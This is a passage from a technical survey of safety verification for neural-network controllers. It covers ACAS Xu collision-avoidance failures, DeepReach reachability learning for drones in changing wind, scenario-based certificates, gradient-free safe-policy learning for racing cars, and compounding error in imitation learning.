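| 140 | 1,113 | 309 | The ownship turns as soon as the intruder is in range, but they still collide |
| 114 | 1,100 | 254 | The ownship is clear of the intruder's path, and the networks turn it back |
| 964 | 1,198 | 499 | The networks hold a right turn too long while vertical separation runs out |
| 111 | 390 | under 500 | The advisory changes from weak left to strong right shortly before the collision |

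The ownship had room to avoid the first collision even without the longer range that Bak and Tran suggest might prevent it. When the networks gave their first turn advisory, the intruder's straight track was about 6,200 feet away. An aircraft flying at 140 feet per second can make a strong turn with a radius of about 2,700 feet, so the ownship could have turned parallel to the track and stayed at least 2,500 feet from it.

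The second collision is worse because the system caused it. If the ownship had flown straight from the published starting state, the aircraft would have passed about 4,260 feet apart. A policy can reduce total collisions and still cause new ones, which a comparison of totals does not reveal.

The fourth collision probably happened because the bearing to the intruder passed from −180 to 180 degrees, which are the same direction but very different numbers as inputs to a network.

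Bak and Tran then looked for conditions under which they could prove the system safe, and succeeded for ownship speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second after checking 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. The proof covers only the version with rounded inputs. Its speed range is also faster than airliners cruise, since 1,000 feet per second is about 590 knots. The third collision in the table occurred at a speed between 950 and 1,000 feet per second. Bak and Tran also proved the rounded system safe for the fixed speeds used in HorizontalCAS, 200 and 185 feet per second, in about a minute.

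Random simulation found some of the same weaknesses but missed the more surprising ones. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters under their assumptions. With both aircraft at the same altitude, batches averaged about 17 collisions, mostly between a slow ownship and a very fast intruder. No simulated collision involved an intruder slower than 928 feet per second, although backreachability had found a collision with one flying at 390 feet per second. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, batches averaged only 0.07 collisions, so more than nine in ten would contain none.

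These results show that the prototype networks can fail even without noise or delay. Bak and Tran didn't run the same search on the original table, so the failures could come from the table, the copying or both.

### ACAS Xu and its neural version in 2025 and 2026

ACAS Xu was standardised without the neural networks. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) describes the standardised version as a set of lookup tables developed by a committee of RTCA, a US aviation standards organisation. RTCA published the first performance standard for ACAS Xu, DO-386, in December 2020, according to sUAS News' *The New ACAS Xu MOPS DO-386* (2021). Katz, Moss and colleagues wrote in 2025 that ACAS X had become an accepted international standard, but that regulators still required TCAS on large aircraft.

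Routine use on drones still depends on further rules. GAO's *Transforming Aviation* (February 2026) reports that U.S. operators need a waiver or exemption to fly a drone beyond the pilot's sight, and must show how the drone will detect and avoid other aircraft. In tests reported that April, Reliable Robotics flew a remotely piloted Cessna for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) with a detect-and-avoid system based on ACAS Xu. According to FLYING Magazine's *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Help FAA Test ACAS X*, the system behaved differently near airports than en route, and the FAA was still developing certification standards for large drones. AVweb's *Reliable Robotics Completes Detect-And-Avoid Flight Testing* reports that the test data will also support RTCA's standards work.

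The neural version is still a research proposal. Limited memory remains a reason to pursue it, since recent flight management computers have only 512 MB. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, report that conventional assurance methods have worked for some low-criticality uses of machine learning in aircraft but are not enough for more critical ones. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants evidence that a network behaves correctly throughout its operating conditions, which no finite set of test encounters can provide.

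Christensen and colleagues propose keeping the network and adding a small table that corrects its errors, a combination called a safety net. If the current state is in the small table, the computer uses the advisory stored there. Otherwise, it runs the network. In tests on HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS, the best networks matched at least 97% of the original table, and the small table corrected the rest. The combined system was almost a thousand times smaller than the original table for HorizontalCAS and more than ten times smaller for VerticalCAS.

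A safety net reproduces the original advisory at every grid point, including any flaws in the table. Christensen and colleagues checked only the grid points, so the states between them need separate verification. An earlier safety-net study verified whole regions between the points, but only for fixed speeds and for aircraft that had already lost vertical separation. Scale is also an open problem, because the full ACAS Xa and ACAS Xu state spaces are up to 10,000 times larger than the notional ones in the 2026 tests.

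## Drones under changing disturbances and networks trained on the reachability equation

The ACAS Xu networks were trained to copy a finished table. Grid solvers cannot produce such a table for most drone models with more than six coordinates, so there are no solved examples to train on. Bansal and Tomlin (2020), in *DeepReach*, removed the need for examples by training a network on the equation that the safety value must satisfy. Tonkens, Yip and colleagues (2025), in *From Space to Time*, used DeepReach to keep a small drone safe among obstacles while the disturbance on it grew and shrank.

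### The equation as a training loss

The equation follows from the recursion for the safety value. In a short time Δ the state moves by f(x,u,d)Δ, so the value changes by about Δ(∂V/∂t + ∇V · f). Putting this into the recursion, subtracting V from both sides and dropping the factor Δ gives the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs variational inequality introduced earlier:

0 = min( l(x) − V, ∂V/∂t + max over u of min over d of ∇V · f(x,u,d) ),

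with V(x,T) = l(x) at the final time T. The terms have the following meanings:

- l(x) − V is the present margin minus the smallest margin on the way ahead. It can't be negative, because the way ahead includes the present.
- ∂V/∂t is the change in value as the clock runs and the state stays put. It is zero or positive, because less time remains in which to fail.
- ∇V · f is the change in value due to the machine's motion, here under the best control and the worst disturbance.

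Suppose a drone's rotors can move it away from a wall at up to 1 metre per second, and the wind can push it towards the wall at up to 2 metres per second. In the strongest wind, the drone gets 1 metre closer to the wall each second even at full speed away from it, so from distance x the true value is V = x − (T − t). The equation holds everywhere, because ∂V/∂t = 1 and ∇V · f = −1 add up to zero, and l − V = T − t is never negative.

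Suppose a half-trained network outputs x − 0.5(T − t). The two rates are 0.5 and −1, so the right-hand side is −0.5 instead of zero. This number is the residual, and calculating it requires the network's output, its slopes and the equations of motion, but not the true value.

DeepReach's training loss is the average size of the residual over randomly sampled states and times, plus a penalty for differing from l(x) at the final time. The penalty is necessary because a network that output the same very low value everywhere would have a residual of zero. Bansal and Tomlin first trained the network only at the final time, where the correct value is known. They then sampled earlier and earlier times, so that correct values could spread backwards as they do in dynamic programming.

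The maximum and minimum in the equation are easy to compute if the control and disturbance enter the dynamics linearly, because the optimal choices for both are then at their limits (bang-bang). *Implicit DeepReach Without Implicit Differentiation* (2026) extends the method to other systems by numerically solving the game between control and disturbance during training.

Both the loss and the resulting control policy depend on the slopes of the network's output. In a network of ReLU units, like the ACAS Xu networks, these slopes are constant within patches of the state space and jump between them. Bansal and Tomlin instead used sine units, which have smooth slopes. They compared sine units with ReLU and two other common units on a standard problem in which one vehicle chases another and the state is their relative position and heading. The sine network misclassified 0.43% of the state space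 by volume, and its mean squared error was about a tenth of the other networks'.

They then described the same chase with six coordinates, three for each vehicle. Training took 17 hours instead of 16 and the error hardly changed, whereas a grid with 100 points per coordinate would have become a million times larger. With a third vehicle and nine coordinates, the network identified states from which the pursuer can force the other two vehicles to collide, which analyzing each pair separately would miss.

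### Exact boundaries and approximate labels

The original loss has two parts, and a poor balance between them can spoil the result. Singh, Feng and Bansal (2024), in *Exact Imposition of Safety Boundary Conditions in Neural Reachable Tubes*, removed the second part by defining the value as

V(x,t) = l(x) + (T − t) × (network output).

At the final time the second term vanishes, so the value is correct there regardless of the network's output. This raised the average verified volume from 0.4% to 33.4% of the state space in a rocket-landing problem with six coordinates, and from 62.3% to 68.6% in a problem with three aircraft.

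A low residual does not guarantee a correct value, even with an exact boundary. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (Feng, Qiu and Bansal, 2025) reports a failure on a very simple problem, a drone moving up and down between a floor and a ceiling. The network's safe set was physically impossible, and none of it passed verification.

They added approximate labels from model predictive control, which chooses actions by simulating possible plans. For each sampled state, a computer simulates 100 random control sequences, keeps the one with the largest minimum margin and generates new variations of it, for ten rounds. The best minimum margin becomes the state's label. The label tends to be too low because the search may miss a better plan. Every later state on the best path also gets a label without further simulation, so 300 starting states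 produced about 10,000 labels in roughly a second.

Long plans are hard to find by random search, so the labels get worse as the horizon grows. Feng, Qiu and Bansal therefore simulated only 0.2 seconds at a time during training and used the network's current value for the rest of the horizon. In a final phase, they penalised the network more heavily for giving a positive value to a state with a negative label.

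The table shows the verified volumes for the simple drone and for an agile drone with 13 coordinates that has to avoid a pillar.

| Training signal | Simple drone | 13-coordinate drone |
|---|---|---|
| Residual only | 0% | 71.3% |
| Labels only | 0% | 43.0% |
| Both | 24.6% | 93.7% |

The true safe set of the simple drone is 26.2% of its state space, so the combined method recovered nearly all of it. The network trained on labels alone failed, even with about ten million of them. The labels give the network the rough location of the safe set, and the residual smooths out their noise and fills the gaps between them. The order of training also matters, since the verified volume for the 13-coordinate drone fell to zero when Feng, Qiu and Bansal sampled all times from the start instead of working backwards.

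None of these drones faced a disturbance. A disturbance makes labels harder to compute because the search must find the best control and the worst disturbance together. In *MADR*, Teoh, Tonkens and colleagues (2025) split the problem into two sets of labels. For one set, they searched over controls while the slopes of the current network determined the disturbance. For the other, they searched over disturbances while the network determined the control. They tested the resulting policies on wheeled robots, drones and a humanoid.

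Labels may not be essential if the training states are well chosen. Park and Tu (2026), in *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, sampled states along simulated paths that followed the network's own control and disturbance, with some random noise. Their results were competitive with those of label-guided solvers. Feng and colleagues object to the residual because it depends on slopes that are hard to learn in problems with many coordinates. The next section describes their alternative.

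### Turning changes over space into changes over time

All these methods fix the limits of the disturbance before training. A drone delivering parcels in a city may meet little wind above the roofs and strong wind between the buildings, in a pattern that nobody has mapped. Training for the strongest wind everywhere would keep the drone out of the streets. Borquez, Nakamura and Bansal (2022), in *Parameter-Conditioned Reachable Sets for Updating Safety Assurances Online*, proposed computing a family of safe sets for different conditions and switching between them in flight. If the condition is the wind strength, each set is valid only while the wind stays within that set's limit. A drone above a street would use the set for light wind, descend, and then be unable to stop in time in the stronger wind below.

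Tonkens and colleagues gave the network the rate at which the disturbance grows, rather than its size, as an input. A drone that flies into stronger wind experiences a disturbance that grows over time. If the wind changes by at most 0.5 m/s per metre and the drone flies at no more than 2 m/s, the wind on the drone changes by at most 1 m/s each second. The network can therefore learn from disturbances that grow steadily over time, without a map of the wind.

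During training, the disturbance limit rises at a constant rate and reaches its maximum, d_max, at the final time. By then, the drone must have reached a fallback zone without hitting anything. In the fallback zone, such as the open air above the roofs, it can hold its position even against d_max. This is a reach-avoid problem with the limit's growth rate as an extra input.

In flight, the drone estimates the current disturbance d and its rate of change, and computes

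t = (d_max − d) / (rate of change of d).

This is the time left until the disturbance would reach its maximum if it kept growing at the current rate. The safety filter then looks up the network's value with t seconds remaining, the point in the training problem where the disturbance limit was d. Suppose the maximum is 0.75 and the current disturbance is 0.30. If the disturbance grows by 0.15 per second, the drone has 3 seconds to get back to the fallback zone. If it grows by 0.90 per second, the drone has half a second, so the filter must keep it much closer to the zone. One network thus covers light wind that is rising fast, strong wind that is nearly steady, and everything in between.

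If the disturbance has several components, the filter uses the shortest of their times. Even in steady or falling wind, it assumes a minimum growth rate of d_max divided by the five-second training horizon.

Always using the highest possible growth rate would be safe if the stated limits and the value function were correct, but Tonkens and colleagues considered it too restrictive. Using the measured rate allows more freedom but does not guarantee safety, since the wind may strengthen faster over the next half metre than it did over the last.

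### Tests of the drone

The simulated drone had four coordinates, two for position and two for velocity, and flew among three buildings. The wind strengthened towards the ground and changed from run to run. The task policy steered towards ten goals in turn and ignored the buildings, so the safety filter had to prevent every crash. Each second, the filter acted 40 times but received only four new wind measurements. At its top speed, the drone could descend nearly half a metre between measurements, and the tallest building was only 2 metres high.

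The model was small enough that Tonkens and colleagues could also solve it on grids, one for each of five growth rates or wind strengths. The grid solutions make it possible to separate the method's errors from the network's. They flew 50 runs of up to 1,000 steps with each filter in the table.

| Safety filter | Runs with a safety violation | Average closest distance to a goal | Average steps before failure |
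|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum wind everywhere, grid | 0% | 1.95 | 1,000 |
| Switching by wind strength, grid | 96% | 1.09 | 415 |
| Switching by wind strength, network | 90% | 1.19 | 472 |
| Growth rate, grid | 2% | 0.78 | 993 |
| Growth rate, network | 34% | 1.02 | 781 |

Switching by wind strength failed even with accurate grid solutions, so the failure comes from assuming that the wind will stay the same. The worst-case filter was safe, but the drone often never left the area where it started. With the new method using grids, the drone got closest to the goals and failed in only one of 50 runs.

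With the network, the same method failed in 17 runs. Tonkens and colleagues attribute most of this increase to errors in the learned value, and many of the failures happened outside the windy areas. When they made the filter more cautious by using the highest of several recent growth rates, the grid version failed less often but the network version failed slightly more. They suspect the extra caution kept the drone higher up, where this particular network was less accurate.

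For the hardware tests, the researchers flew a palm-sized Crazyflie drone among stacks of boxes and tracked it with cameras. The drone's model had six coordinates, and adding two growth rates made eight, too many for a grid. Instead of flying the drone in real wind, the researchers added a calculated disturbance to the velocity readings that the controller received. The fans in the room were only for illustration, because the edge of a fan's airflow destabilised the drone and its wind was hard to measure. The drone crashed in four of five flights when the filter switched by disturbance strength and in none of five with the new method.

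The difference is large for such a small test, but five clean flights are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45% at 95% confidence, so they do not show that the network was more reliable on hardware than in simulation. The false readings also tested only how the filter responds to a reported disturbance. Real gusts would push the drone off course, and the filter would have to estimate their strength from noisy data.

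### Shrinking a learned safe set

Errors like those behind the 17 failed runs can be partly corrected after training. Lin and Bansal (2022), in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, keep the network and apply a stricter threshold. Instead of treating every state with a positive value as safe, they look for a level δ above which rollouts succeed:

1. Draw N random states with a learned value above δ. In the first round, δ is so low that it excludes nothing.
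2. Simulate the network's own safety policy from each state.
3. If any rollouts fail, raise δ to the highest learned value among the failed starting states and return to step 1.
4. If all N rollouts succeed, stop. The corrected safe set contains the states with a learned value above δ.

This is a form of scenario optimisation, which replaces a condition on infinitely many cases with the same condition on a random sample. Lin and Bansal prove that if the procedure stops and

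N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + 1),

then with confidence 1 − β, at most a fraction ε of the corrected set is unsafe. For ε = 0.001 and β = 10⁻¹⁶, this takes 75,683 rollouts per round.

They tested the procedure on a simulated car, using a network whose training they had deliberately stopped early. The procedure ended in the fourth round with δ = 0.37, and in a separate check only three of a million states in the corrected set led to failure. For a fully trained network, δ was −0.0016, which means the network had been slightly too cautious and the safe set could grow. In a nine-coordinate problem with three cars, the correction removed 26% of the learned safe set.

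Because a single δ has to exceed the worst error found anywhere in the state space, a large error in one place shrinks the safe set everywhere. Singh and colleagues saw this with a simulated robot driving among five obstacles. Two networks identified 92% and 95% of the true unsafe volume, but their verified volumes were 41% and 61%. The less accurate network probably made larger errors in the narrow gaps between obstacles, which would require a larger δ.

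Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, reduced this sensitivity by allowing some rollouts to fail. If k of N fail, the certified failure rate ε is the solution of

sum from i = 0 to k of C(N,i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N−i) = β,

where C(N,i) is the number of ways to choose i rollouts from N. They prove that conformal prediction gives the same bound. In the three-car problem, lowering the required safety level from 99.999% to 99.974% increased the verified volume from 56% to 81%. They also retrained networks on the rollout results, with more weight on errors that made unsafe states look safe. For a rocket that had to avoid no-go zones on its way to the landing pad, this raised the verified volume from zero to 19% at a safety level of 99.99%.

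### What the certificate covers

The certificate limits the average failure rate over states drawn at random from the corrected set. It does not guarantee that any particular state is safe, and the unsafe states may be close together. If the safe set were a six-dimensional box, a smaller box spanning 32% of each coordinate's range would fill only 0.1% of the larger one's volume. The drone could fail from every state in that smaller box, and a certificate for ε = 0.001 would still be correct.

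The sampled states also differ from those that a machine visits. Lin and Bansal sampled evenly from the set, whereas a task policy that keeps steering the machine towards an obstacle brings it to the edge of the set repeatedly. Errors near the edge are the most likely to make an unsafe state appear safe, so the failure rate in use can be higher than the certified rate.

Lin and Bansal leave worst-case disturbances to future work in both of their studies. Using the network to select the disturbance in the rollouts would not solve this problem, because if the network's estimate for a state is wrong, the gust it selects as most dangerous there may be wrong too.

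*ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) addresses a cause of false-safe errors that arises earlier, in the training loss. In the example of the drone and the wall, the true value was x − (T − t). When more than a third of a second remains, the guesses x − 0.5(T − t) and x − 1.5(T − t) both have a residual of size 0.5, so DeepReach penalises them equally, although the first could cause a crash and the second only makes the drone too cautious.

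ConDR trains the network towards a value slightly below the true one. Its main loss penalises only errors on the dangerous side, measured from a target shifted by a safety margin ε. Further terms stop the network from classifying everything as unsafe. The exact solution of the shifted problem is never above the true value, and never more than ε(T − t) below it. With ε = 0.1, the target for the drone at the wall is x − 1.1(T − t), which would still be a safe estimate if the wind reached 2.1 metres per second instead of 2.

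Givens and colleagues compared ConDR with DeepReach and MADR on four systems with 3 to 13 coordinates. ConDR had the lowest share of unsafe states classified as safe and the lowest collision rate, and its filter intervened only slightly more often. They also proved that if the residual exceeds zero on the dangerous side by at most c at every state and time, raising the threshold to cT ensures that no unsafe state is classified as safe. This guarantee would cover every state under the worst allowed disturbance, but a finite sample can only show that the residual bound probably holds. *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function* (2024) offers deterministic guarantees for learned reach-avoid sets, using a value function with a provable limit on how fast it can change between nearby states.

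## A racing car trained on computed safe actions

DeepReach learns the safety value and derives the control policy from its slopes, so errors in the slopes cause errors in steering. With bang-bang control, a computer can instead work out which control limit is better in many sampled states, and a network can learn these answers through supervised learning.

### One yes-or-no label for each control

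In *A Classification-based Approach for Approximate Reachability*, Rubies-Royo, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2018) trained a separate classifier for each control and each disturbance at each time step. Each classifier is a network that chooses between the upper and lower limits of its control or disturbance. The method applies to machines whose controls and disturbances enter the equations of motion linearly. In these machines, the best limit for one control doesn't depend on the choice for the others, so a drone with four controls needs four two-way choices instead of one choice among 16 combinations.

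Training starts at the last time step and works backwards. At each step, the computer does the following:

1. Draw random states.
2. From each state, simulate one step with every control and disturbance at its lower limit. Simulate the rest of the horizon with the classifiers already trained for later steps, and record the outcome.
3. Switch one control to its upper limit for the first step and simulate again. If the outcome improves, label that control "upper", otherwise "lower". Repeat for the other controls.
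4. Label each disturbance in the same way, but choose the limit that makes the outcome worse.
5. Train this step's classifiers on the labels.

This produces 140 classifiers for a horizon of 2 seconds, steps of 0.1 seconds, four controls and three disturbances. In some problems the best policy stops changing as the horizon grows, so the seven classifiers for the earliest step are enough.

The classifiers were tiny, with two hidden layers of 20 units. In a test with two coordinates, a grid solver took 20 seconds and the classifiers took 10 minutes. With four coordinates, the grid solver took three days and the classifiers half an hour. The classifiers took about an hour on problems with six and seven coordinates.

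Rubies-Royo and colleagues prove that, for systems without a disturbance, the computed safe set may be too small but never too large, as long as the model is correct. They decide whether a state is safe by simulating the learned policy from it. Wrong labels can only make that policy worse, so if it succeeds, the best policy would too. The guarantee still holds with a disturbance if the worst disturbance policy is known in advance. If the disturbance policy also has to be learned, it may be weaker than the true worst case and make unsafe states look safe.

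In the seven-coordinate test, a small drone followed a simple planned path around obstacles. Rubies-Royo and colleagues computed how far the drone could stray from the plan, so that the planner could enlarge every obstacle by that distance. In flight, a real drone, a Crazyflie, stayed well within the computed distance. However, they had trained its controller against a learned disturbance, so the result was not guaranteed.

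### Labels from a value network

In the 2018 method, each label requires a simulation to the end of the horizon, so doubling the number of steps requires about four times as much total simulation. The gradient-free method that Feng and colleagues published in September 2026 trains a value network alongside the policy. Each label then requires only one simulated step, because the network's value at the next state replaces simulation of the rest of the horizon.

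Suppose a racing car is 0.50 metres from a barrier on its right (the numbers here are invented). Its control is steering, and the disturbance is a sideways drift. The computer tries both steering limits with the drift at its midpoint, and both drift limits with the steering at its midpoint. It reads the value of each resulting state from the network.

| Steering | Drift | Value one step later |
|---|---|---|
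| Full left | None | 0.42 |
| Full right | None | 0.30 |
| Centred | To the left | 0.40 |
| Centred | To the right | 0.32 |

The control's label is full left because that makes the value highest, and the disturbance's label is drift to the right because that makes the value lowest. The computer needs only two simulated steps for each control and disturbance, and the simulator can be a black box.

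On a wide straight, full left and full right might lead to values of 1.201 and 1.200. The difference is probably smaller than the network's error, so the label could easily be wrong. Feng and colleagues give such labels less weight, then train the policy network to minimise the weighted squared difference between its actions and the labels.

Feng and colleagues also train the value network, using equal numbers of one-step and rollout targets. For a one-step target, the computer applies both labels together. If the present margin is 0.50 and full left with drift to the right leads to a value of 0.38, the target is the smaller number, 0.38. For a rollout target, the computer runs the policy network for up to five steps. If the margins are 0.50, 0.45, 0.40 and 0.36, and the value at the last state is 0.34, the target is the smallest of these, 0.34.

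One-step targets keep the value close to what the best action would achieve. Rollout targets reflect what the policy network does, including its mistakes. For a simple car with three coordinates, the success rate stayed within about 0.3 percentage points of a grid solution whether the targets were all of one kind or mixed.

### Moving backwards through time windows

Each target depends on values at later times, so an error near the end of the horizon can spread to the beginning. Feng and colleagues divide the horizon into windows and give each its own value and policy networks. For an 8-second task, they use 16 half-second windows of ten time steps each.

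Training begins with the last window, where the value at the final step is known exactly. When the networks for a window are nearly trained, a correction phase runs the learned policies from many states to the end of the window. The new target is the lower of two numbers, the smallest margin along the way and the value at the window's end. Errors that make an unsafe state look safe get extra weight. The networks then stay fixed, and their values become the starting point for the window before.

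These precautions substantially raised the success rate on a task in which two cars meet at a bottleneck. The full method succeeded in 99.71% of rollouts. Success fell to 85.53% without the extra weight on dangerous errors, to 65.57% without the correction phase, and to 9.32% with one network for the whole horizon instead of separate windows.

Feng and colleagues also replaced the labels with policy gradients, a common reinforcement learning method that adjusts a policy in the direction that improves its predicted outcome. Success fell to 92% with predictions from one-step rollouts and to 81% with predictions from rollouts of up to five steps. Training took 97 to 211 minutes instead of 81, and results varied much more between training runs. This is probably because a rollout's safety depends only on its worst moment, so most of its actions receive no useful signal.

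### Why 286 failures gave a false-safe rate of 100%

In the narrow passage task, a stranded vehicle blocks part of a road. Two cars approach from opposite ends and must reach their goals within 8 seconds. One has to give way early, even though driving straight on would bring it closer to its goal at first. A single policy controls both cars, whose combined state has ten coordinates.

In the second task, a drone must fly through a one-metre-square opening in a wall while keeping its speed and rotation within limits. Its state has 13 coordinates. The drone's starting states were random, whereas the cars started at opposite ends of the road, facing their goals at low speed.

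For comparison, Feng and colleagues trained DeepReach with added labels from model predictive control. They also trained with reinforcement learning, using a reach-avoid method for the cars and, for the drone, ISAACS, which trains a controller against a learned adversary.

| Task and method | Success | False-safe rate | States called safe | Verified volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, DeepReach with labels | 2.50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
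| Cars, reinforcement learning | 3.52% | 99.97% | 99.97% | 0% |
| Cars, gradient-free method | 99.71% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Drone, DeepReach with labels | 0.63% | 1.95% | 2.06% | 0% |
| Drone, reinforcement learning | 0% | 67.67% | 67.67% | 0% |
| Drone, gradient-free method | 4.82% | 0.14% | 3.73% | 3.65% |

The cars had a false-safe rate of 100% despite a success rate of 99.71%. The false-safe rate counts only states whose rollouts fail, which were 286 of 100,000 here. The network classified every starting state as safe, so the rate was 286/286. Those classifications were arguably correct, because all the starting states were safe by construction and a better policy would have succeeded from them. DeepReach had a false-safe rate of 0% because it classified no state as safe, although its policy nearly always failed.

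The verified volume is more informative here. For the gradient-free method, it was 100% of the starting region, because the failure rate was well below the permitted 1%. Over the whole state space, it was 3.76% and the policy's success rate was 5.32%, because most random states put the cars in hopeless positions, such as facing away from their goals or heading for an obstacle at high speed.

The drone's 4.82% also reflects starting states from which no policy could succeed, mostly because gravity pushes the drone past the limit on vertical speed. The true share of safe states is unknown, so this number does not show how close the policy is to the best possible one. Two planners that searched for actions by simulation did worse, at 0.3% and 2.1%. The learned value was conservative and classified as unsafe about a fifth of the states from which the policy succeeded.

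### Eighty coordinates and two adversaries

To test much larger problems, Feng and colleagues used a network in which one "publisher" influences many "subscribers". Each subscriber has its own control, but the publisher has none. The problem splits into small parts, so its exact solution is known even with 40 or 80 coordinates.

The gradient-free method and DeepReach were almost equally accurate. With 80 coordinates, their false-safe rates were both about 2.1%, and their mean squared errors were 0.023 and 0.026. ISAACS had a false-safe rate of 26% and an error of 5.9. The gradient-free method therefore works with many coordinates, but it did not have the large advantage on this simpler problem that it had in the narrow passage. This problem also had no complicated interactions to learn.

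None of the tests so far included a disturbance. Feng and colleagues added one that acted against the control in two further problems. In one, a robot had to avoid a person who could turn twice as fast. Out of 20,000 rollouts, the learned value wrongly classified 206 states as safe, compared with 1,569 for a grid solver, whose solution had numerical errors where the value changed abruptly.

In the other problem, two pursuers tried to catch an evader in a walled field with an obstacle in the middle. The learned pursuers caught an evader controlled by a standard planner in 88% of trials, but caught the learned evader in only 42%. A policy's measured robustness can depend heavily on how good the test adversary is.

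### Racing from an overhead image

The largest test was a simulated race for F1Tenth cars, which are a tenth of normal size and reached 10 metres per second. The network's 16,390 inputs consisted of a 128-by-128-pixel overhead image of the track around the car and measurements such as speed and steering angle. The image covered a larger area at higher speeds so that it showed enough of the track ahead.

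DeepReach would need equations describing how each pixel changes as the car moves. The gradient-free method only needs to simulate the car with both limits of each control, draw the resulting images and compare their values. Training on 20 tracks took about an hour.

The disturbances were sideways drift and a loss of steering and acceleration. The network also took the limit on these disturbances as an input, so one network could work under different conditions. In the main test, a car at top speed could drift sideways at up to 1.1 metres per second.

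Feng and colleagues used the learned value as the barrier function in a safety filter for a poorly tuned racing controller. For a batch of possible actions, the filter predicts each next state under the learned disturbance and checks which actions meet the barrier condition. If none do, the learned safety policy takes over.

In 50 trials of 40 seconds, the filtered car had no collisions, either on the training tracks or on three new ones. Its average speed was above 9 metres per second on both sets of tracks. Without the filter, 56% of runs on the training tracks and 48% on the new tracks ended in a collision. The filter clearly helped a bad controller, but the test does not show how much it would help a good one.

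They then moved the method to a small physical car with a top speed of 1.5 metres per second, after further training on 20 smaller tracks. The car completed 10 laps of a new track without a collision, averaging 1.07 metres per second. Without the filter, it collided three times in the first lap.

Feng and colleagues doubled the disturbance limit used in the simulated race to cover delays of about 50 milliseconds and differences between the simulated and real controls. The new limit allowed for a sideways drift of up to half a metre per second at full speed. A laptop drew the overhead image from a map made during a slow first lap, and an external motion-capture system tracked the car's position, so the car did not have to recognise the track through a camera.

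### When full left and full right are not enough

In some tasks, restricting actions to their limits causes worse problems than chattering. Feng and colleagues give the example of a machine on a knife-edge ridge, where any full-strength action sends it over the side. They prove that, without a disturbance, restricting the policy to the limits can lower the safety value by at most

L_f × L_V × C × K,

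where K is the number of steps and C is the largest distance from any allowed action to the nearest combination of limits. L_f is the most that the next state can change per unit change in the action, and L_V is the most that the value can change per unit change in the state. If one step can cost at most a centimetre of margin, 100 steps can cost at most a metre. Rapid switching usually keeps the real loss much smaller.

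This restriction can only make the method too cautious when there is no disturbance, but when there is one, it also restricts the adversary, so the computed value could be too high. Feng and colleagues expect the restriction to be a problem in tasks that need fine control, such as handling objects with a robot hand.

They also sample training states from the entire state space, which becomes wasteful when there are many coordinates and frequent contact with objects. They suggest collecting states from rollouts instead, but the policy would then learn mostly from states that it or its teacher has visited, which can cause a well-known problem in imitation learning.

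### How a copied policy drifts from its teacher

Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, trains a policy to reproduce an expert's actions in the states the expert visited. A small mistake takes the policy to a slightly unfamiliar state, where it is more likely to make another. Researchers have known about this problem, called compounding error, since the 1980s.

If a copied policy has a 0.1% chance of a mistake at each step and never recovers from one, it spends an average of about 4.9 steps off course in a 100-step run and about 18.8, nearly four times as many, in a 200-step run. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) shows that, without further assumptions, no learning algorithm can avoid this quadratic growth. Foster and colleagues later found that a different loss can prevent it in some problems with discrete states and actions, according to *Action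 Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025).

Steering angles and motor forces are continuous, and errors in them can grow much faster. If each step enlarges a deviation by 10%, one centimetre becomes 1.2 metres after 50 steps. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can grow exponentially even in systems that seem easy to control, if both the expert and the copy are simple policies. Changing the learning algorithm does not help unless the learner can interact with the system. More complex policies and demonstrations that cover a wider range of states can reduce the problem. So can action chunking, in which the policy chooses several actions at a time.

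In a method called DAgger, the expert labels the states the copy reaches, and training continues with the new labels. Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning* that asking an expert repeatedly is often too expensive or impossible for safety-critical systems. A computed teacher is much easier to consult, because the gradient-free method can label any state the simulator can represent, including states a good driver would never reach.

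### Projecting a network onto safe controllers

In *Provably Correct Training of Neural Network Controllers Using Reachability Analysis*, Sun and Shoukry (2021) prevent unsafe drift by restricting which policies the network can represent. Within each linear patch of a ReLU network, the action is Kx + b, where x is the state and K and b are fixed numbers.

The method divides the state space into cells and the possible values of K and b into boxes. For each cell and box, it calculates a region containing every state the machine could reach in one step. A cell is unsafe if every box could lead from it to an obstacle or to another unsafe cell. The method repeats this check until it finds no more unsafe cells, so each remaining cell has at least one box that always leads to a safe cell.

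Each safe cell has its own small network, which can learn by imitation or reinforcement learning. After training, a projection changes the output layer's weights just enough that K and b lie inside a safe box in every patch that overlaps the cell. For example, if the box allows slopes from −2 to −1 and training produces a slope of −0.8, the projection moves it to −1. Finding the new weights is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently.

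If the model is correct, the combined controller is provably safe indefinitely from every state in the safe cells. The proof does not guarantee that the machine reaches its goal, which needs a separate check. If a cell's network fails that check, only that network needs more training.

Sun and Shoukry tested the method on a simulated wheeled robot with three coordinates. With ordinary imitation learning, the robot collided from some starting states, even when the network had three hidden layers of 128 units. Networks with only four hidden units per cell avoided collisions from the same states after projection. A small physical car also completed several laps safely, using a model that included a bounded disturbance to account for modeling errors.

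This certainty takes a lot of computation because the method divides the whole state space into cells. In a test on simple linear systems, going from 2 to 10 coordinates raised the number of cells from 69 to 17,664, and the time needed to compute the connections between them from less than a second to 2.7 hours. Each extra coordinate only doubled the number of cells in this test, and a finer division would have taken far longer.

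### Imitation under uncertain conditions

Even a perfect copy can drift if the real machine differs from the model or meets unexpected wind. Gahlawat and colleagues therefore split the distance between the expert's path in the model and the copy's path in reality:

total gap ≤ policy gap + uncertainty gap.

The policy gap and the uncertainty gap have separate remedies. The policy gap is the distance between the expert's path and the copy's path when both follow the model. The uncertainty gap is the distance between the copy's path in the model and its path in reality.

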